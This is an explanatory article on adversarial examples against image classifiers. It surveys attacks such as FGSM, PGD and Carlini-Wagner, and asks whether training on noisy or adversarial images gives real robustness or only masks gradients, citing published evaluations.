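# Training on perturbed inputs as a defence against adversarial examples: robustness or masked gradients?

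## Adversarial examples, perturbed training data and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in pixel values and return a label. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look identical, one of which a network misclassifies as a yield sign.

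According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, many of which turned out to be ineffective. One family of defences adds perturbed copies of the training images, with their correct labels, to the training data in the hope that the network learns to ignore such changes. Some of these defences did make networks harder to fool. Others only made the gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples, which attackers could still find by searching differently.

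Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear classifier to explain why such a small change can matter. The classifier scores an input x by the product w·x, where w is a vector of weights. If an attacker adds or subtracts ε at every input value, choosing the sign that matches the weight, the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so thousands of changes too small to see can together change the score a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

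### Budgets and threat models

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change an input, and it is meaningful only with a specified norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031 in some papers), the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is common for CIFAR-10. But an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Each budget therefore allows some changes that the other does not, so robustness under one does not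 establish robustness under the other.

What counts as a "small" perturbation depends on the data. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits after ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They concede that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones, but defend the convention by arguing that a network that fails against these attackers will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

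A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and how the defence works. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on their own network and uses them against the target. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on labels returned by MetaMind, a commercial service, and MetaMind then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they computed on the substitute.

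Evaluators prefer the white-box setting because a designer should assume that attackers will learn how the defence works, a principle cryptographers have long accepted. But attackers must also use this knowledge, which they do in an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attack to be of very little use.

### The attacks

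Nearly all white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. L is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. An attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss, using the sign of each component of the gradient ∇ₓL to decide whether to increase or decrease the corresponding pixel value.

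The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method requires a single gradient computation. It would be the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget if the loss were linear in x, but when the loss curves within the budget, the step may produce an input that the model still classifies correctly.

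Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. With random restarts the attacker runs it again from new starting points and keeps the worst result for the defender, which lowers the risk that one unlucky start decides the outcome.

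Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In the ℓ2 version the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z(x')ᵢ is the logit of class i, which is the network's score for that class before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The function f falls to zero when the logit of class t equals the highest logit among the other classes, and a positive κ requires a wider margin. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to keeping the change small, and a binary search finds a suitable value of c for each image.

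Using logits turned out to be important. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the cross-entropy loss, until then the usual choice, did worst. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ (roughly one millionth) around an unaltered image, compared with one half at the nearest adversarial example. Their attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks trained with defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

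*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress stalls. One raises the cross-entropy loss, while the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and found lower accuracy than the papers reported for all but one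 network. For 13 networks, the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which a careful evaluator adds adaptive attacks.

### Ways to perturb the training data

Mądry and colleagues state what a defender would ideally do as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

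The training objective is to choose weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change to each image within the perturbation budget. Finding that change (the inner maximum) is exactly the attacker's problem, and nobody can solve it exactly for a network of useful size. Methods of perturbing training data differ in what they use instead of the exact solution.

Random noise is the substitute for adversarial perturbations that takes the least computation. In Gaussian augmentation, the designer adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to copies of the training images. This trains the network on typical perturbations rather than the worst ones. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that this is inefficient because zero-mean noise has, on average, no overlap with any given direction, including the one an attacker would pick. In their MNIST test with a perturbation budget of ε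 = 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave an error of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Their noise was uniform or ±ε rather than Gaussian, but the argument about zero mean applies to both. The 17.9% may overstate the defence's robustness, because the test used the same one-step attack that produced the training data.

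Adversarial training runs an attack on the current network, trains it on the resulting examples, and repeats with the updated weights. The attack may be FGSM, which roughly doubles the number of gradient computations, or PGD, which multiplies it by the number of steps.

A designer can also compute the attacks on other networks that are already trained. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) mix such examples into the training data because the network being trained cannot affect how strong they are.

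Blending, which needs no attack, trains the network to predict a weighted average of two images' labels from the same weighted average of the images. This is meant to make the network behave more smoothly between the training examples. Random transformations, such as cropping, rescaling or padding an image by random amounts, are an older way to enlarge a training set. Some defences also apply them when the trained network classifies an image, which changes the analysis of gradients considerably.

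### Gradient masking, learned or built in

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training image. This classifier has no gradient to follow, but an attacker can build a smooth imitation of it, attack the imitation, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a more precise definition, in which a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. The paper still lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken.

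Researchers had doubts about training on perturbed data from the start. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM using the network's own gradients succeeded on 10.12% of images. Examples made with a substitute network, built using only the target's output labels, succeeded on 38.54%. The attacker with less information succeeded almost four times as often, so there were adversarial examples that FGSM could not find by following the network's own gradients. When the researchers trained with ε = 0.3 instead, both rates fell to around 1%, and they concluded that training on larger changes gives real protection. Both attacks took a single step, so the results don't show how well the network would resist PGD, which takes many.

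A network can mask its gradients with its weights alone. When it gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Weights that multiply all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's predictions. Croce and Hein give an example of a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. At ε = 0.031, its accuracy was 79.67% under their PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% under the variant whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits.

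In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish two sources of gradient masking. A network may learn during training to make gradient descent fail, for instance by acquiring gradients that point the wrong way. Or a designer may build the defence so that it masks gradients whatever the network learns. They call the second kind obfuscated gradients.

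Single-step training shows most clearly how a network learns to mask its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues point out that when FGSM replaces the inner maximum, two very different kinds of network achieve a low training loss. One is robust, with a low loss everywhere within the budget. The other has a loss surface that curves sharply near each image, so FGSM lands on harmless points and misses damaging ones elsewhere within the budget. The training objective does not favour the robust network over the masked one.

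After training on perturbed data, a network has the same layers as an undefended one, is differentiable in the usual way, and gives the same output each time for the same input. Any gradient masking must therefore be in the weights, unless the defence also includes a non-differentiable or random step when it classifies. The distinction between masking built into a defence and masking learned in training is not entirely sharp, because Athalye and colleagues count some accidental numerical problems as obfuscation. Learned masking is harder to spot, because a description of the defence would reveal a rounding step or a random crop, but a badly curved loss surface shows up only in experiments.

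Where a designer does build something in, Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients, each with its own remedy for the attacker:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step of the defence is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. The attacker runs the real step forwards and puts a smooth approximation in its place when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomises the network or its input. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.
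- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence passes the input through many rounds of computation, which makes the gradient through the whole chain enormous or almost zero. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the chain.

In "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

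### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should not occur if a white-box attack is working properly. The list applies to both learned and built-in masking.

1. Single-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attacker can do everything that a single-step attacker can, and then continue. If PGD finds fewer adversarial examples than FGSM, the search has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
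2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker has all the information of a black-box attacker and the gradients besides. If the gradients make the attack worse, they are misleading.
3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. Without a limit the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues add that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image into uniform grey, on which no classifier can do better than guess.
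4. Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. Blind sampling, with 100,000 points or more per image, is a very inefficient way to find a rare point in thousands of dimensions. If it succeeds where the gradient-based search failed, the gradient was no guide.
5. A larger budget does not help the attacker. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one, so success can only stay level or rise, and a much larger budget should raise it a lot.

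The third sign still appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which reports an iterative attack on ResNet-20, a standard type of image network, with ε = 255/255, so the attacker could set every pixel at will. The network kept an accuracy of 16%. Robustness is not a plausible explanation, and the researchers attribute the result to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss.

All five signs come from comparing attacks, so an evaluator has to run several attacks to see any of them. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, since two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images. Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

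### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, but an attack can also miss one that different settings or another attack would find. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and further attacks can only lower it.

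This differs from ordinary testing, where accuracy on a random sample is as likely to come out too high as too low. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the measured risk as biased downwards, so the error always makes the model look more robust. It calls the gap between measured and true risk the model's "obscurity to the adversary". A network with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack misses.

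Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a few networks, both bounds exist and are close together. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that had been trained so that its robustness at ε = 0.3 could be proved. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is between those figures. The original paper had reported 96.38% using its own attacks. Most defences have no useful proof, so only the upper bound is available.

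A high robustness figure can later collapse because the first attack was weak, so the collapse alone does not establish masking. Some evaluators have stopped PGD too early, and others have tested with FGSM alone or with the same attack that generated the training data. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but that one defence required a million. They suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack's success rate still rises.

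An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong loss function. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences without needing new techniques, although the designers of almost all of them had already tested them with adaptive attacks. One of the thirteen masked gradients on purpose. In several others, the problem was the loss function chosen by the first evaluators, which could reach its highest value at a point that the network still classified correctly. In such a case, even a perfect optimiser would have made the defence look robust, although the gradients were accurate. To show that a defence masked its gradients, an evaluator therefore needs evidence about the gradients themselves, such as one of the five signs or a direct look at the loss surface, as well as lower accuracy under a stronger attack.

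## Training on images with Gaussian noise

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed Gaussian augmentation as a defence, together with a small change to the network's architecture. They train the network to keep its average loss low over noisy versions of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

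Zantedeschi and colleagues approximate the average over the noise by making ten noisy copies of every training image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they set σ to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, reasoning that σ should roughly match a change people would not notice.

They argue that adversarial training strengthens a network in very few directions, usually one per image, so an attacker can pick another, whereas noise covers many. They prefer Gaussian noise to uniform noise because it makes small changes more likely than large ones, so the network should learn to lower its confidence gradually as inputs get further from the original image. On two toy datasets, concentric circles and half-moons, training with noise produced smoother confidence contours than training on FGSM examples. But those datasets have only two dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the result may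 not carry over to images.

### The bounded ReLU

The change to the architecture concerns the activation function, which each unit of the network applies to its input. The usual choice, the ReLU, turns negative values into zero and passes positive values on unchanged. Zantedeschi and colleagues also cap the output at a constant t, which they set to 1:

$$f_t(x) = \min(\max(x, 0),\ t)$$

The idea is that a small perturbation can grow from layer to layer, and the cap limits how far. They support it with two bounds on how much a change δ in the input can alter the network's output F. For a network with ordinary ReLUs the bound is

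$$\|F(x) - F(x+\delta)\| \le M\|\delta\|$$

where M multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference. For the bounded ReLU they give

$$\|F(x) - F(x+\delta)\| \le t\,\|\mathbf{1}\|$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. They conclude that the cap makes the network more stable.

The second bound does not contain δ, so it allows the same change in output however small the change in input. It therefore cannot rule out adversarial examples, which by definition involve small changes in input. With ten classes and t = 1, the bound is √10 (about 3.16) in the Euclidean norm. The outputs are lists of probabilities, which can never be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, so an undefended network also satisfies the bound. The first bound shrinks with δ and still holds with the cap in place, but the cap gives no reason to expect a smaller M.

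### What the first tests measured

Zantedeschi and colleagues' main white-box test applied FGSM in small increments until the network changed its answer. An undefended network kept an accuracy of 52.07%, and Gaussian augmentation with ordinary ReLUs raised this to 73.96%. They also measured robustness as the average size of the change needed to alter the answer, divided by the length of the image vector. That figure rose from 0.202 to 0.440. The full defence, with the bounded ReLU, scored 69.56% and 0.471. They do not say which dataset these figures come from. They claimed only that attackers would need changes large enough to be "visually detectable", not that the defence was completely secure, and showed MNIST digits that the attack had visibly damaged.

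The 52.07% figure is a reason to distrust the test. An attack that keeps enlarging its perturbation until the classification changes should fool an undefended network on nearly every image, but this one failed on about half. The robustness measure has the same weakness, because it depends on the attack finding a small perturbation that causes an error. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which is rarely the smallest such perturbation in Euclidean distance.

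They used stronger attacks, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, only as transfer attacks, with examples computed on an undefended network of another design. Against the transferred Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST, the noise-trained network scored 97.87% and the undefended one 93.10%. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network scored 76.61%, slightly below the undefended network's 77.79%, and the full defence scored 74.78%. None of these tests measures how well the defended network resists a strong iterative attack that uses its own gradients.

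### The attack by Carlini and Wagner

In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran that test in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, with the same values of σ. They applied their ℓ2 attack without modification to the first 1,000 test images, targeting a random wrong class for each. It succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the changes it needed.

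| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise and bounded ReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The full defence, which combines training on noise with a bounded ReLU, increased the size of the change needed to fool the network by 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. Training on noise alone increased it by 30% and 18%, so the bounded ReLU added almost nothing. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases it by much more.

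They also contradict the claim about visibility. A perturbation of length 0.56, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2.6 of the 255 brightness steps, and one of length 0.67 changes each by about 3.1. A viewer who misses the smaller change is unlikely to notice the larger one.

The Carlini–Wagner attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so its 100% success rate proves little by itself. Better evidence is that the changes it found were only slightly larger than those for an undefended network, even though it used only the defended network's own gradients, with no approximation or averaging. If the defence had masked its gradients, the attack would probably have failed on some images or found only much larger changes. Slight masking could have made the attack overestimate the size of the change needed, in which case the real gain in robustness was even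 smaller than it appears in the table.

Zantedeschi and colleagues also found that, on MNIST, Gaussian augmentation with ordinary ReLUs cut the average length of the loss gradient from 0.0609 to 0.0244, which they took as a sign of a smoother network. A shorter gradient can mean either a smoother loss or masked gradients, but here it was still long enough for an ordinary attack to follow. With the full defence, the average gradient length was 0.0753, longer than in the undefended network.

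Gaussian augmentation therefore failed as a defence because its benefit was small, and the first tests were too weak to show how small. Masked gradients played little or no part in the failure.

### Why random noise misses the adversarial direction

The noise in the CIFAR-10 experiment was much larger than the attacks it failed to stop. Each of the 3,072 values contributes about σ² to the squared length of the noise, so a typical length is

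$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$$

The noise has a typical length of 2.8, five times the 0.56 that the attacker needed against the undefended network. But the attacker's whole perturbation points towards the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, while the noise is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions. Its component along any one of them, including the one towards the boundary, is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.05.

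Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.56 away. A noisy copy crosses it only if the noise component towards the boundary exceeds about 11 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2 in 10²⁹. If the boundary is 0.2 away, or 4 standard deviations, about 3 copies in 100,000 cross it. At a distance of 0.12, about one in a hundred does. With ten copies per image, the noise will rarely cause an error during training unless the boundary is very close, so training will do little to push a more distant boundary further away.

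The measured gains are consistent with this explanation. Training with noise alone increased the mean distance by 0.62 on MNIST (σ = 0.3) and by 0.10 on CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.05). Both gains are about two standard deviations, roughly as far as the noise often reaches in a given direction. However, two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

High dimensionality also undermines the argument for using normally distributed noise. In two dimensions many noisy copies fall close to the original point, but in 3,072 dimensions the length of the noise varies by only about 0.04 around 2.8, so practically all the copies are equally far from the image. Training therefore includes hardly any examples at intermediate distances, which the network would need to learn to lose confidence gradually.

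Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already proved a general version of this result in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). For a linear classifier with n input values, a change in a random direction must typically be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the answer. The factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the larger ImageNet photographs they used. The result extends to neural networks if the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is flat enough.

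Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the best change, but only from combinations of m randomly selected perpendicular directions. If the input has n dimensions, these combinations capture on average a fraction m/n of the squared length of the direction towards the boundary, so the attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. In their tests on four networks, with m between n/100 and n/4, the average lengths were within 10% of the prediction.

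A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and ten noisy copies of it cover at most ten directions. Within those directions, the shortest adversarial change is about √(3072/10), or 17.5, times as long as the shortest one overall. A network could learn to resist every combination of an image's ten noise patterns without its nearest adversarial example moving any further away. Ten random directions are therefore less useful than one well-chosen direction, even though noise explores more directions than one FGSM example per image, as Zantedeschi and colleagues said.

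### From errors in noise to distance from the boundary

The same geometry can be used in reverse, to estimate the distance to the boundary from how often a network errs on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a flat boundary at a distance d from an image. The network errs on a noisy copy when the component of the noise towards the boundary exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate μ is Φ(−d/σ), and therefore

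$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the decision boundary is flat, an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 puts it at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. The typical length of that noise in 3,072 dimensions is 5.54, more than 20 times as much. A network can therefore classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to the original. For the boundary to lie 0.5 away, the usual ℓ2 limit for adversarial perturbations, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million.

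Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. The networks had ordinary training, Gaussian augmentation or, on CIFAR-10, adversarial training. Most images were close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted.

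Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error. Gaussian augmentation had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. Ford and colleagues conclude that training on noise moderately improves adversarial robustness, which agrees with the small gain that Carlini and Wagner measured. This independent support is useful because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the defence themselves.

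Networks trained on noisy images still make errors on noisy images. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, had an error rate of at least one in a thousand on each of about 40% of the test images. For those images, the formula gives a distance to the boundary of at most 0.31, well below a budget of 0.5.

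Ford and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, implies that the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), provided that μ is below one half. A flat boundary achieves this maximum. They estimated these distances with 200 steps of PGD and found that the five networks they tested were already close to the maximum. Such networks can therefore gain much more robustness around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. The theorem does not directly bound the distance from the clean image, for which the flat-boundary formula remains an approximation.

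### Accuracy in noise as a check for masking

Counting errors on copies of images with random noise added requires no gradients, so masked gradients cannot distort the result. A defence that moves the decision boundary away from the images should usually improve accuracy in noise too. Ford and colleagues applied this check to several ImageNet defences that earlier work had shown to mask gradients, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and random resizing and padding. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so their designers could have discovered the problem with this test, which takes a few lines of code.

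A defence that works can also fail the check. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ changes, but at σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a threshold that the network appears to apply, turning pixels black or white. The threshold removes small changes and violates the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat.

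High accuracy on noisy images is not evidence that a network trained with Gaussian noise is robust, because it was trained on the same kind of images. Carlini and colleagues recommend using increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to test defences that are claimed to be generally robust, but warn designers not to train on it. To judge a noise-trained network, an evaluator needs attacks that search for errors.

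### Gaussian noise as a baseline in recent work

Noise training still appears in comparisons, and its results against recent attacks are much the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods in *PRBench* by their resistance to random changes as well as to attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The network trained with uniform noise had an accuracy of 94.17% on clean images, 0.28% under 10 steps of PGD, 0.05% under 20 steps and zero under AutoAttack. The network trained with PGD had a lower clean accuracy, 83.83%, but kept 46.34% under AutoAttack.

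These results are compatible with the 18% gain in distance on CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so moving the nearest adversarial example from 0.56 to 0.66 hardly affects accuracy. The results also confirm that noise training leaves the gradients usable, since PGD fooled the network on almost every image and succeeded more often with more steps.

A variant in the same comparison draws several random changes per image and concentrates on those with the highest losses. Its accuracy was 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD but zero under 20 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack and under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues do not investigate the gap, but one would expect it if the network had masked the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Training with random noise therefore does not guarantee that a network avoids masking if the objective goes beyond a simple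 average of the losses.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a network trained on Gaussian noise, though they report only its resistance to random changes. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, it correctly classified 70.46% of noisy copies, counting only images that it had classified correctly without noise. The figure was 30.6% for the ordinary network and 91.54% for the PGD-trained network. Adversarial training therefore gave more resistance to strong Gaussian noise than training on Gaussian noise did. At the lowest level the two were almost equal, at 99.48% and 99.23%, and the noise-trained network's accuracy on clean images was almost ten points higher.

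In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian augmentation as a baseline on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their own method adds noise inside the network, shaped to resemble the disturbance that attacks cause there. Gaussian augmentation generally protected better against weak and moderate attacks, and their method against strong ones. Adversarial training did better than their method. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, its accuracy was 74%, compared with 57% for theirs. The Gaussian baseline also adds noise when the network classifies an image, which makes its gradients stochastic, so its results do not apply to networks that receive noise only in training.

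Increasing σ produces noisy training images farther from the originals, but it also lowers accuracy. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, the test accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested on the same noise fell from 94.8% at σ = 0.025 to 62.2% at σ = 0.25. Training at σ = 0.1 also reduced accuracy on images with severely lowered contrast from 85.66% to 19.36%.

Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, found another drawback in a task where the right answer can also be calculated for altered images. A network had to locate a cube's corners in a picture of 41 by 41 pixels. As σ rose from 0.005 to 0.17, the network reacted less to changes that should not affect its answer, but its error on clean images grew steadily. From about σ = 0.1, its overall vulnerability began to rise again, because it had also learned to ignore small changes that reflected a real shift in the cube's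 position. Other defences combine the noise with, for example, penalties on the network's outputs, or majority voting and a proof of robustness.

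## Gaussian noise combined with penalties on the network's outputs

While running a control experiment for *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) found a defence that takes little compute. Their main method trains a network to give similar logits to an image and to an adversarial example made from it. To measure how much the pairing itself contributed, they paired random training images instead, usually from different classes. To their surprise, the network still resisted PGD well. They had added Gaussian noise to the training images, but noise alone gave a robust accuracy of only about 25% on MNIST. Adding a penalty on the logits raised this to as much as 86.4%, not far below the 93.2% of adversarial training.

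### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Clean logit pairing splits a batch of m noisy training images into pairs and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|Z(x_i)-Z(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2$$

Here Z(x) is the list of logits for image x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The expected squared distance between the logits of two randomly drawn images is twice the variance of the logits across images. The penalty therefore pulls the logits of all images towards a common value, while the cross-entropy loss pushes the classes apart.

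Kannan and colleagues suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, which makes the network less confident. They tested this with logit squeezing, which penalises the norm of the logits directly, and it did slightly better than clean logit pairing on MNIST. Logit squeezing produced the 86.4%, against 40 steps of PGD from a single start with ε = 0.3. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing kept 39.1% accuracy against a ten-step attack, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. Unlike adversarial training, both penalties add almost no computation to training.

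It is not obvious why either penalty should move the decision boundary, since dividing every logit by ten reduces both penalties without changing any of the network's predictions. Every adversarial example still fools the network. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from how the penalty interacts with the noise and the cross-entropy loss during training.

### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

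The main method, adversarial logit pairing, penalises the distance between the logits of each image and those of its adversarial example. Kannan and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255 and attacks of at most ten steps. They reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong label, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing.

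In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the publicly released ImageNet network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

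Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that it was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, with a dip close to the image. PGD needed more steps as a result, but it still succeeded using the network's own gradients, so the main fault in the first evaluation was stopping the attack too early.

### Larger steps and thousands of restarts

Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing distorted the gradients more. Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks trained with these methods, so Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10, and tested each network on 1,000 images.

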